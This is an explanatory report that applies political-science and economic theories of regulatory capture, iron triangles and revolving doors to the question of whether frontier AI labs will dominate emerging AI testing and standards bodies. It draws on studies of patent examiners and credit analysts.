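# Iron triangles and revolving doors in AI oversight: does the capture of US regulators predict who will control AI standards bodies?

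## What iron triangles and revolving doors are, and who sets standards for AI

During the twentieth century, several American industries, including railroads and arms makers, gained lasting influence over the federal agencies that regulated them or bought from them. Political scientists trace much of that influence to two arrangements. An iron triangle is a stable alliance of a congressional committee, an agency and an interest group that trade support and keep outsiders from influencing a policy. A revolving door is the movement of people between a regulator and the firms it regulates. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for example), now deal with new bodies that test those models or write standards for them. Will the labs come to dominate these bodies as the older industries dominated their agencies?

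Who sets AI standards matters because outsiders have few ways to check a lab's products. Claims about the safety of AI systems rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce or assessors that they pick, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, a proposal from September 2026. This slightly overstates the case, since government units in the United States and Britain also test some models. But outside evaluators get access at each company's discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) notes.

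OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who expected industry to provide most of the money because skilled staff and large-scale testing are expensive. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. If he is right, the tests may shut out rivals or miss dangers that the labs would rather not discuss, but limiting the labs' involvement would deprive the testers of money and expertise for no gain if he is wrong.

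### The triangle in defence procurement

Newspapers were using the phrase "iron triangle" by the mid-1970s. *Iron Triangle*, a web page of early quotations, includes one from a California paper of December 1974 that named the three corners as the legislators who vote for a project, the beneficiaries who get the money and "the bureaucrats who hand out the cash". Gordon Adams, an analyst at the Council on Economic Priorities, applied the phrase to weapons buying in *The Iron Triangle* (1981). He argued that people and money flow between contractors, the executive branch and Congress, and that the resulting alliance "excludes outsiders and alternative perspectives".

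Each corner of the triangle gives something that the other two need. Members of the congressional committees that oversee the military provide money and legal authority for weapons programmes. The Defense Department provides contracts, research funds and early knowledge of what it plans to buy. Contractors give the committee members campaign money, much of it through political action committees (funds that companies and other groups set up to support candidates), and jobs in their home districts, which bring votes. They also give the department technical information, lobby Congress for the programmes it wants, and offer many officers and officials a second career.

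Rock's essay for the US Army War College, *The Role of Lobbyists in the Defense Budget and Procurement Process* (1986), describes two cases. The A-7 attack aircraft stayed in the budget for years although the Air Force wanted no more of them. During the debate over the FB-111 bomber, its maker, General Dynamics, hired John Stirk, the defence adviser to Senator Robert Morgan. Stirk kept advising Morgan while on the company's payroll, and Morgan became a leading advocate of the aircraft. This sequence fits the theory well, but we cannot know from it what Morgan would have done without Stirk.

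Rock also reports counterarguments. By the time a weapon's budget is large enough for Congress to review, the weapon has already beaten its competitors inside the Pentagon, so a contractor can change little more than the number Congress buys. Contractors also teach officials about new technology and sometimes bring competition into a decision that had none. Rock viewed lobbyists favourably on balance.

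Iron triangles can also fail to keep outsiders from contesting the laws they produce. *The Iron Triangle Manifested*, a National Defense University case study, describes an Air Force plan to lease KC-767 tanker aircraft from Boeing instead of buying them as usual. Congress passed legislation allowing the lease. A critic at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said Air Force leaders had never mentioned needing the tankers until they saw the money. Other members of Congress, the press and watchdog groups then objected, and many hearings and investigations followed.

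### Capture, revolving doors and issue networks

A regulator restrains an industry instead of buying from it, so the industry gains from lenient rules or from rules that keep competitors out. An agency can favour the industry without taking a bribe or even doing so consciously, because of incentives that Mitnick describes in *Iron Triangles*, a reference article. The agency's budget depends on what legislators think of its performance. Performance is hard to measure, so complaints influence their judgment, and many of the complaints that reach the oversight committee come from the regulated industry. To justify its decisions, the agency also needs technical evidence that the industry often controls. Senators from states where the industry is important can hold up the appointment of a hostile regulator, and hardly anyone else follows the proceedings.

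Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, through its own efforts, steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. A rule that benefits an industry is not proof of capture, because the rule may also be good for the public, or it may be a bad rule that an official sincerely believed in. Mitnick's example of the second case is Joseph Eastman, the long-time chairman of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads and later trucks and barges. Economists have since concluded that the commission protected carriers from competition, but Eastman believed that he was serving the public and, Mitnick thinks, would have been insulted by any suggestion otherwise.

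Capture is a result that an iron triangle, as a structure, may produce. An industry can also capture an agency in which no congressional committee takes much interest, and the members of a triangle can fail to get what they want, as the tanker lease shows.

People move through the revolving door in both directions. Those who enter government from industry bring knowledge of how the business works, along with its assumptions and friendships. Those who leave for industry take inside knowledge and contacts with them, and the prospect of leaving may affect how they behave in office. Rock reports that in the years before 1986, about 540 people a year moved from the Defense Department to contractors and about 25 moved the other way. The true numbers were probably higher, because the count left out congressional staff and a 1975 study found that about a third of those who had to report a move did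 not. Of the last eleven commissioners to leave the Interstate Commerce Commission before a 1970 study by Robert Fellmeth and associates, nine went to work for the regulated industry or for law practices that represented it, and two retired.

Figures like these show that people moved, but not whether the moves changed any decision. Mitnick notes that companies will hire even regulators who were tough on them, because they value the expertise. Governments respond with cooling-off periods, during which officials who have left office may not take certain jobs or contact their old agency. These rules have gaps, since a lawyer who may not yet appear before the agency can still advise colleagues who do.

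Not every policy field has a triangle. In 1978 the political scientist Hugh Heclo proposed the idea of the issue network, a loose set of people who know a policy field and argue over it, with no fixed membership and nobody in control. Mitnick describes how something similar replaced triangles in many fields once consumer groups, more demanding courts and, occasionally, presidents became involved. Many of the same people stayed for decades, but no single interest could count on winning.

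Parts of AI policy already look like this. Elham Tabassi, formerly the chief AI adviser at the US government's standards institute, now directs an AI programme at the Brookings Institution, a think tank. Tabassi wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article on AI oversight with Kat Duffy of the Council and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency. The three criticise industry funding of safety specifications, which people in a closed alliance with the labs would be unlikely to do.

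### Who tests AI models and who writes the standards

Most of the evidence on capture concerns regulators, but few AI oversight bodies are regulators. A regulator has legal power to make binding rules and punish violations. For example, the US car-safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards that manufacturers must meet. The closest equivalent in AI is the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. It can demand information and evaluate models, and the Commission can fine model providers.

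A testing agency measures and reports but cannot keep a product off the market. The US testing agency for AI is a Commerce Department unit that began as the US AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Companies take part voluntarily. The unit receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In October the White House was planning to bring in three of the US unit's senior officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The UK institute is a government research body that tests frontier models and also cannot block them.

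Standards bodies write technical specifications or tests, which are usually voluntary until a law, contract or court relies on them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent, is the US government's measurement laboratory and publishes a widely used framework for managing AI risk. AI is one of many subjects NIST covers, and its own AI work extends to centres for manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also been CAISI's acting head since July 2026 (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

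The main international forum is SC 42, the joint AI subcommittee of the standards organisations ISO and IEC. National delegations vote there, and they often include company employees. In Europe, JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes technical standards that support the EU AI Act.

A self-regulatory organisation makes and enforces rules for its own members, who fund it and partly run it, sometimes under a government supervisor. The usual American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokerage firms fund it, the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it, and its board must have more public representatives than industry ones. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the business.

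The labs cite FINRA as the model for their project, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). But they plan to start without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that SAFA would set standards for testing before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but that its enforcement powers remain unspecified. Without government oversight or specified enforcement powers, SAFA resembles a standards body more than it resembles FINRA. The Frontier Model Forum, an older industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, shares safety research and recommended practices among its members but does not police them.

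### How a voluntary standard gains force

Voluntary standards can be worth capturing because many of them later become close to compulsory, in one of several ways.

A legislature or agency can cite a standard in law. American states and cities do this with the National Electrical Code, which a private association writes. A 1995 federal law requires agencies to use voluntary consensus standards where practical. A statute can also reward compliance without requiring it. For example, Texas's 2025 AI law includes substantial compliance with a NIST risk profile among a company's possible defences.

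The European Union has a more systematic method, the presumption of conformity. The AI Act states its requirements in general terms, such as that a high-risk system must be accurate and robust. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards that fill in the detail, and JTC 21 drafts them. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then show in some other way that it complies with the law. Most firms will prefer to follow the standard, so the people on the drafting committee decide much of what "accurate" and "robust" mean in practice.

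Buyers can make a standard mandatory by writing it into their contracts. The Defense Department, for example, requires contractors that handle certain sensitive information to follow a NIST security publication that is only guidance for everyone else.

Courts also consult standards when they decide whether a company took due care. Following the industry's usual practice helps a defendant but does not settle the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radio to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried one at the time, but the court said that an entire industry can lag behind what prudence requires. A standard that the labs wrote for themselves would help a lab in court, but a judge could still find the standard too low.

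Hassabis's proposal would add a more direct route. Labs would at first volunteer their models for review up to thirty days before release. Once the review had been shown to work, it would become a condition of selling in the United States. The most important decisions might then come early, while the scheme is still voluntary and outsiders have little reason to watch.

### What a successful prediction would require

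The labs could come to control AI standards for reasons unrelated to iron triangles. The older cases would have predicted that outcome only if the same conditions are present, the same mechanism is at work, and the rules or tests move toward what the labs want.

Only some of the conditions in the old cases of regulatory capture apply to AI oversight. Regulators in those cases depended on industry for information and on a congressional committee for money, expected their next job to come from the industry, and worked in obscurity. AI testers also depend on the labs for access, and the Council on Foreign Relations article calls people able to test frontier models the scarcest resource. But AI oversight is less obscure, because AI safety is front-page news. A private body such as SAFA would also have no congressional budget to defend, so it would have one less reason than an agency to please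 a committee.

To count as an iron triangle or a revolving door, influence has to work through traded support or through careers. If a testing agency adopts a lab's method because nobody else has one, the agency is depending on the lab's expertise, which could happen with no committee involved and no official looking for a job. A president may also simply prefer light regulation. President Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" in September 2026, according to ABC News. A policy like that may suit the labs even if they haven't captured anyone.

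Movement in the rules is the hardest part to establish, because it takes a record of what the labs asked for and what the drafts and final rules contained. Gomez alleges something closer to the opposite of leniency, rules that only the largest labs can afford to follow, so a search for lenient rules alone would miss it. Sometimes a lab and the public also want the same thing. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, and if Congress agreed, it would take much more evidence than OpenAI getting what it asked for to show capture.

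## What theories of capture predict

Writers on regulation agree that industries often influence their regulators, but disagree about when the influence begins, which firms gain from it and whether the officials notice it. They would therefore look for different signs of influence in an AI standards body.

### Subgovernments and ageing commissions

The idea behind the iron triangle is older than the phrase. *The Political Process* (1955), by the political scientist J. Leiper Freeman, examined federal policy toward Native Americans and described a "subsystem" in which the Bureau of Indian Affairs, the congressional committees above it and the interested groups settled many questions among themselves. The journalist Douglass Cater called such a cluster a "subgovernment" in *Power in Washington* (1964). In one of his examples, a committee chairman, an Agriculture Department official and the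 sugar industry's lobbyists largely decided who could sell how much sugar in the United States.

Both writers assumed that presidents and most members of Congress are too busy to follow narrow subjects, so specialists make the decisions. Theodore Lowi, in *The End of Liberalism* (1969), put much of the blame on vague laws. He argued that when Congress does not say what it wants, the agency works out the law's meaning with whichever groups have organised. On this view, an instruction to "make AI safe" is more likely to lead to capture than a list of forbidden outcomes. A subgovernment should be easy to recognise because the same few people write the rules for years and their proposals pass with little change.

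The political scientist Marver Bernstein argued in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) that capture happens gradually, over a commission's life cycle. A public grievance builds until Congress passes a law. The young commission is zealous but inexperienced, and it fights a better-organised industry in court. The public then loses interest, which leaves the commission with few allies. It seeks good relations with the firms it deals with every day and eventually comes to protect them.

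An 1892 letter helped inspire this theory. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to lean toward the "business and railroad view of things" as it got older. But the letter is one interested lawyer's forecast, as Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, and it is not evidence that the commission did what he expected.

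### Stigler and the $1 billion rule

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that most regulation serves the industry from the start, whereas Bernstein's commissions begin on the public's side. In Stigler's account, the industry gets this regulation in exchange for giving the party in power votes and resources such as campaign money. Governments can compel people, which companies cannot, and an industry can use that power to get cash subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products or fix prices. Stigler expected industries to prefer limits on competitors to cash, since new firms would enter to share the cash. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Stigler's article became the standard reference for "regulatory capture", although it never used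 the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

Stigler argued that the losers put up with this because a scattered group finds it harder to organise than a compact one. He borrowed the idea from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago publication.

If a rule moves $1 billion from 100 million people to five firms, each person loses $10 and each firm gains $200 million. Together, the firms could spend almost $1 billion to get the rule and still profit. The people would lose just as much in total, but nobody would pay more than $10 to avoid a $10 loss, and spending an hour reading the proposal would take up more than $10 worth of most people's time.

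Even $10 is far too high an estimate, because one person's money hardly affects the outcome. Suppose that every $10 million of lobbying, on either side, shifts the chance of the rule passing by ten percentage points. A firm that spends $10 million gains $20 million on average. A person who gives $10 shifts the chance by one in ten million and saves, on average, a ten-thousandth of a cent. If all 100 million people gave $1 each, they would have $100 million and could probably block the rule, but each of them does better by leaving it to the others. If one person in a hundred gives $1 anyway, the opponents have $1 million, while five firms that each put in 5% of what they stand to gain have $50 million. The firms may also be tempted to leave the spending to one another, but there are only five of them, so they can meet and agree on what each will pay.

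The result changes if some of the losers are large. A corporate customer who would lose $50 million of the billion has good reason to spend a few million opposing the rule. Stigler expected this, and found that people in licensed occupations worked for businesses less often than people in unlicensed ones, which suggests that business employers had fought off licensing. The labs sell to many big companies, so a standard that raised prices would meet organised opposition. The future victims of a dangerous model don't know who they are, so a standard that let one through might not.

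Politics can also favour small firms over big ones. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they processed and the largest only 3.8%. Stigler thought this was typical of regulation in industries with many firms, since even small firms have votes and allies in Congress. If so, a government AI regulator would come under pressure to regulate start-ups less strictly, and labs that wanted to keep out rivals would do better with a private body that they controlled.

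Stigler's evidence was mixed. He compared truck weight limits across 48 states in the early 1930s, when railroads wanted to hold trucks back. States set looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads made longer hauls (and so competed less with trucks) and where roads were better. These three factors accounted for half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. But a regulator who cared only about the public would also allow heavier trucks on better roads. His results on when states began to license occupations were weaker, and he admitted they were not robust. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, called the economists' version of capture theory the most promising, but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research behind it. A later article in ProMarket put overclaiming first among the faults of Stigler's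 paper.

### When other groups push back

Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's, corrected the theory in 1976. His politician wants support from both producers and consumers, so he gives neither side everything it wants. Suppose a product costs $10 to make, and buyers want 30 million units minus 1 million for every dollar of the price. A monopolist would charge $20. If a regulator lets the price rise from $10 to $11, the industry gains $19 million and consumers lose $19.5 million. The last increase, from $19 to $20, gives the industry only $1 million more and costs consumers another $10.5 million. A politician who needs the industry's money may well allow the first increase, but would allow the last only if he gained more than ten times as much support from each dollar of profit as he lost from each dollar of consumer losses. The regulated price therefore ends up between the competitive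 price and the monopoly price, and it moves when one side gets better organised.

The politician in Peltzman's theory would give the labs less than they ask for, and even less after a frightening accident. In a later essay on Stigler, Peltzman added that even a rule with real benefits for health or safety can reduce competition. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes two of his examples. Drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large firms can afford far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but the cost of complying led many small banks to close or sell. An AI standard could also reduce competition without anyone at a lab having planned it, so a test that is too expensive for small developers would not prove Gomez's charge of a cartel.

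In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson treated Stigler's kind of case as one of four. The cases differ in whether few or many people expect to receive the benefits, and whether few or many expect to bear the costs. The AI examples in the table are illustrations added for this report.

| Who benefits | Who pays | Wilson's name | What usually happens | A possible AI example |
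|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Many | Client politics | The small group quietly wins | A certificate that only large labs can afford, with higher prices for everyone else |
| Many | Few | Entrepreneurial politics | Nothing passes until an advocate or a scandal rouses the public | Safety tests that delay the labs' releases |
| Few | Few | Interest-group politics | Organised rivals bargain, and neither wins for good | A rule that helps frontier labs against makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download |
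| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | The result follows public opinion | A public testing laboratory paid for by taxes |

The $1 billion rule is client politics. Mandatory safety testing looks more like entrepreneurial politics, at least at first, in which case Wilson's theory predicts that a law will need a campaigner or a disaster to pass. Its supporters may lose interest after it passes, while the firms that pay for the testing stay involved. Bernstein's life cycle describes a similar decline, but Wilson did not think it was inevitable.

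### Regulators who hide what they know

A regulator can help a firm just by withholding evidence. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models a firm, an agency and Congress. The firm's costs are either high or low, and only the firm knows which. Congress pays those costs, so a low-cost firm profits if Congress believes its costs may be high. The agency investigates and sometimes finds proof, which it can hide but not forge. The firm therefore has a reason to reward the agency for reporting that it found nothing.

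Such rewards are inefficient because bribery risks prison, and a dinner or a vague hope of a job is worth less to the official than it costs the firm. If giving officials $1 of value costs the firm $(1 + λ), a firm with D dollars at stake can give them at most D/(1 + λ) in value. With $200 million at stake and a cost of $4 for each $1 of value, the firm can offer officials up to $50 million in value. To keep the agency honest, Congress would have to pay it at least $50 million for revealing the proof.

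A cheaper option for Congress is to reduce what the firm gains from the secret. For example, it can reimburse more of the firm's actual costs, although the firm then has less reason to save money. The 1991 version of *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* also reports that an interest group has more power when it gains from keeping Congress uninformed than when it gains from informing it, because keeping Congress uninformed takes only the agency's cooperation.

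Laffont and Tirole assumed that Congress serves the public, which they admitted was an oversimplification. They suggested that the "agency" in their model could also stand for an agency and its oversight committee acting together, and "Congress" for the rest of the legislature. The model then describes an iron triangle that hides information from outsiders.

Their theory fits AI testing well, because the main product of testing is information. A tester who found a dangerous capability and left it out of the report would help a lab more than most changes to the written standard could. The theory also implies that rigid tests and compulsory publication are sensible defences against capture, though they might look like bureaucratic clumsiness to an outsider.

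### Capture without self-interest

All the explanations so far involve someone gaining something. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor James Kwak (2014) doubted that such gains fully explained why American bank regulators so often sided with banks before the crash of 2007–2009. In the 1990s, a Californian sued Citibank over credit card late fees. During the case, the main regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. This freed Citibank from California's law, and the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. The officials may have sincerely believed that simpler rules would make credit cheaper.

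Kwak suggests that regulators come to share an industry's views for social reasons. They trust people who seem to belong to their own group, defer to people of high status and dislike disappointing people they often meet. At a bank in 2010, a bank regulator told an executive, "No, I'm one of you," after the executive mistook the regulator for one of the staff setting up the new consumer protection bureau.

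The psychology has some experimental support. Members of a Swiss military training programme trusted people in their own platoon more than others, although platoons were assigned at random. In another experiment, people who were given a "star" label after a trivia quiz, effectively at random, received better offers in a bargaining game. It is much less clear whether such effects are strong enough to change a regulation. Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that these effects decided the outcome.

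Kwak expects cultural capture to be strongest where regulators resemble the people they regulate, the industry has high status and a social purpose, the two sides know each other socially, and the questions are so technical that the public interest is hard to identify. AI seems to meet most of these conditions. But regulators' sense of identity can also protect an agency from capture. Kwak's example is the Environmental Protection Agency, which tends to attract people who want to protect the environment. People who join an AI testing unit because they fear advanced AI may likewise resist the labs, or they may identify with lab employees who share that fear.

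### Two models of an official who wants an industry job

The prospect of an industry job could make an official softer or tougher on firms. Under the leniency hypothesis, officials go easy on firms so that those firms will hire them. Under the skill hypothesis, officials who want industry jobs regulate harder or better, because firms pay for proven expertise.

Both fit into one small model. An official earns *w* a year in government and would earn *v* in industry. Acting strictly changes the chance of getting the industry job by *d*. It also has a value *b* to the official, which combines pride in the work and hopes of promotion, minus the effort. The official acts strictly if

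*b* + *d* × (*v* − *w*) > 0.

The variable *d* is negative under the leniency hypothesis and positive under the skill hypothesis. Suppose the industry job pays $500,000 a year more. If strictness lowers the chance of getting it by 20 percentage points, the official gives up an average of $100,000 a year and will be strict only if *b* is worth more than that. If strictness raises the chance by 20 points, the official gains the same amount on average and may be strict even without caring much about the work. A wider pay gap makes either effect larger, so high salaries at the labs are not evidence of leniency on their own.

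There are good reasons to expect regulators to be lenient. Zingales's chapter in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* argues that a regulator's skills are specific to one industry, and that many of the best jobs for someone with those skills are inside it. Laffont and Tirole consider the prospect of a job a more common means of influence than bribes. They quote J. Ronald Fox, a former assistant secretary of defence, who thought such jobs could have a "subtle, but debilitating effect" on officers who oversee contractors. But Laffont and Tirole also list public-interest law firms among officials' future employers, and those firms would presumably prefer someone who had been tough on industry.

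The economist Yeon-Koo Che argued in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (1995) that officials who hope for industry jobs have a reason to learn the industry well, which makes them better at supervising it. Che also argued that a government may even want to tolerate some collusion. A firm has no reason to buy off an inspector who has found nothing, so the hope of a corrupt bargain can make inspectors search harder. The government gains if the extra searching uncovers more than the bargains conceal.

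David Salant's *Behind the Revolving Door* (1995) models how regulators who favour a future employer can benefit a utility's customers as well as the company. A power company must spend heavily on plants that last for decades. Once it has built them, a regulator may be tempted to cut prices so far that the company cannot recover its money, and a company that fears this will build too little. Commissioners who expect to work for the company later have a reason to treat it fairly. Something similar might happen in AI if labs gave testers more access because the testers, as possible future colleagues, had a reason to protect the labs' secrets.

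The two hypotheses have opposite implications for cooling-off periods. A long wait protects the public if officials are lenient in order to get jobs, but if they work hard to get jobs, it removes that incentive and may discourage able people from joining the government. Even under the skill hypothesis, an official could make a test needlessly complicated to become one of the few people who understand it. Economists have tried to tell the hypotheses apart using career records.

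### Heclo's objection

Most of these theories assume that a small set of players controls a policy. Heclo, in *Issue Networks and the Executive Establishment* (1978), thought this was no longer true of much of American government. He called the iron triangle "not so much wrong as it is disastrously incomplete", and noted that the idea came largely from early studies of agriculture, water and public works. He saw issue networks instead, in which many people cared more about the issue than about material gain and had influence because others considered them knowledgeable. President Carter's energy plan, for example, began among experts with ties to conservationists. The planners largely bypassed people concerned with the wider economy, and last-minute changes followed.

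The usual reply is that triangles survived in some fields while networks developed in others. Adams found a triangle in weapons buying three years after Heclo wrote. A teaching page, also called *Iron Triangles*, accepts that many more groups lobby now than in Cater's time, but says his method is "alive and well" because a Washington directory still lists the executive, legislative and private parties for each subject. This is weak evidence, since a directory shows who works on a subject, not whether they cooperate. The defence example is better evidence, and it suggests looking for triangles in programmes that give money to a few recipients and that other people have little reason to follow.

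In AI policy, hundreds of people may argue in public about whether to test models, while a dozen decide what score counts as a pass.

### What would prove capture

With so many theories available, almost any rule can look like capture. The economist Roger Noll noted that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Stigler thought that researchers could infer the purpose of a law from its effects, and Carpenter and Moss reject this. For them, capture also has to be intentional on the industry's part, and consistent or repeated. To show it, a researcher needs

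- an account of the public interest that is specific enough for critics to prove it wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- action by the industry, with intent, that was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Carpenter and Moss accept that this demanding standard will miss some real cases. They think the old airline board probably comes closest to meeting it, but even there they find industry intent and action hard to prove. They also separate weak capture, in which the public still gains something from the regulation, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the regulation or with a completely new one. Recent complaints have mostly concerned what they call corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. Stigler worried more about firms that use rules to block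 competitors.

For an AI body, a researcher could start from a claim such as "a test should detect dangerous abilities before release", then compare successive drafts with the labs' requests. This approach would miss some plausible kinds of influence. If an official goes easy on a lab in the hope of a job that the lab has neither offered nor hinted at, the lab has done nothing that counts as capture, though the public may be just as badly served.

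### Predictions for an AI standards body

1. **Membership.** If a subgovernment forms, the same few people from the labs, the testing agency and Congress will write the standards for years, and outsiders' comments will change little. Heclo's theory predicts turnover, public quarrels and no clear winner.

2. **Timing.** Bernstein would expect a new government tester to be strict at first and to soften as the public loses interest. Stigler would expect it to suit the labs from the start. An industry-funded body such as SAFA might never have a strict youth, so it is a poor test of Bernstein's theory.

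3. **Who gains.** Corrosive capture produces easy tests for everyone. Stigler's main theory predicts expensive requirements that keep out small developers, while his evidence on oil quotas suggests that a government body would grant those developers exemptions. A private body could combine an easy test with an expensive certificate.

4. **Public attention.** Peltzman's theory implies that the labs will get only part of what they want, and that they will lose ground after an accident. Wilson's implies that mandatory testing will pass only with a campaigner or a scandal behind it. If standards do not respond to public alarm at all, both theories are in trouble.

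5. **Missing findings.** Following Laffont and Tirole, the written standard may look strict while unfavourable test results go unreported. Comparing the testers' raw results with their published reports would be the best check, and legislators who suspect a problem should give testers less discretion.

6. **Job seekers.** The leniency hypothesis predicts that officials who later join a lab were gentler than their colleagues, above all toward that lab and shortly before they left. The skill hypothesis predicts that they found more faults or designed harder tests.

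7. **Officials who stay.** If cultural capture is at work, even people who never seek a lab job will drift toward the labs' views, mostly on technical questions without a clear answer. A ban on taking lab jobs would then help less than it would under the leniency hypothesis, and hiring testers from outside the labs' social circle would help more.

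## Statistical studies of officials who move to industry

Economists have tested the leniency and skill hypotheses on patent examiners, credit analysts, lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and other people whose decisions and later jobs are on record. Nobody has done this for a standards committee, so any lesson for AI depends on how similar committee work is to these jobs. Some studies found that people who left for industry had been lenient towards it, and others found that they had been tougher or more accurate than colleagues who stayed. These results are partly compatible, because someone can be good at the job in general and still go easy on one future employer.

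### Patent examiners

The most detailed evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent and how much the patent covers, and many leave within a few years for law firms that file applications for inventors. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start on as much as $160,000. The office's letters name both the examiner and the law firm, so each side knows who the other is. Supervisors have to approve junior examiners' decisions but rarely have time to check them.

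Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them, and then to lists of where former examiners went on to practise. About 63% were granted.

Simply comparing approval rates would not be enough. Suppose that Examiner A approves 74% of the applications from a law firm that later hires her, and 64% of those from other firms. The firm may just write better applications. To find out, we can look at how often other examiners approve the same firm's applications. The percentages below are invented.

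| | Firm that later hires Examiner A | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 74% | 64% |
| Other examiners | 66% | 64% |

Examiner A favours the firm by 10 points. Her colleagues favour it by 2, presumably because its applications are slightly better. The other 8 points are specific to A and this firm. If A were generous to everyone, both of her approval rates would be higher, but the 8 points would stay the same. Tabakovic and Wollmann made this comparison across all the examiners and firms at once, adjusting for the year of the decision. Examiners approved their future employers' applications about 8.5 percentage points more often than expected. Less strict versions of the comparison gave gaps of up to 11.9 points.

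The office sends each application to a small specialised group and then assigns it to an examiner in that group more or less at random. Examiners therefore could not have produced the gap by choosing a favoured firm's easiest cases.

But the gap alone does not prove that examiners were looking for jobs. An examiner may have applied to a firm because he admired its work, or the firm may have hired people who had happened to approve its applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked at firms that might have hired an examiner but did not. An examiner who wants to live in Chicago, for example, has a reason to please several firms there. Examiners approved applications 5 percentage points more often for other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer. The gap for actual employers was also larger when job offers were more likely, averaging 16 points in years of strong private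 job growth and 7.4 points in weak years.

The best check on whether patent examiners favor prospective employers uses the location of their universities. Graduates often look for work near where they studied, and the examiners who left the patent office did so too. While still at the office, these examiners approved more applications from law firms near their old universities. Examiners who stayed showed no such pattern, so loyalty to the area is a poor explanation. Examiners chose their universities years before they reviewed these patents, so it is hard to argue that the approvals came first and led to their interest in the firms.

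The leniency also affected the patents themselves. Examiners usually make applicants narrow their claims, which adds about 65 words of qualifications to the shortest claim, but they added 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words for firms that later hired them. The patents they granted these firms also received 21–27% fewer citations from later patents than others did, and citations are a common but rough measure of quality.

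The study's main limit as a guide to policy is that Tabakovic and Wollmann could not observe how hard examiners would have worked without the prospect of a law-firm job. When departing examiners dealt with firms other than their future employers, the patents they granted received about 6–9% more citations than those their colleagues granted. If law-firm jobs were banned, the office might therefore lose some of its better people. The data also don't show whether anyone made a deal, because an examiner who merely avoided annoying people she might soon ask for a job would produce the same pattern.

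### Credit ratings and lobbying fees

Credit rating agencies grade the risk that a borrower will fail to repay. Their analysts are private employees, but they judge companies that may later hire them. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, compared analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before changing jobs, analysts inflated their ratings of their future employers, but not of the other firms they rated. Market measures of the companies' credit quality indicated that the ratings of future employers also became less informative, which would not be expected if analysts had sincerely thought highly of these companies and wanted to join them for that reason.

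Tabakovic and Wollmann put the effect at roughly 10% of a standard deviation in the ratings, which is modest. They also doubt that results for private analysts carry over easily to government employees, who face less market pressure. If markets do discipline analysts, the same temptation could have a larger effect on government employees.

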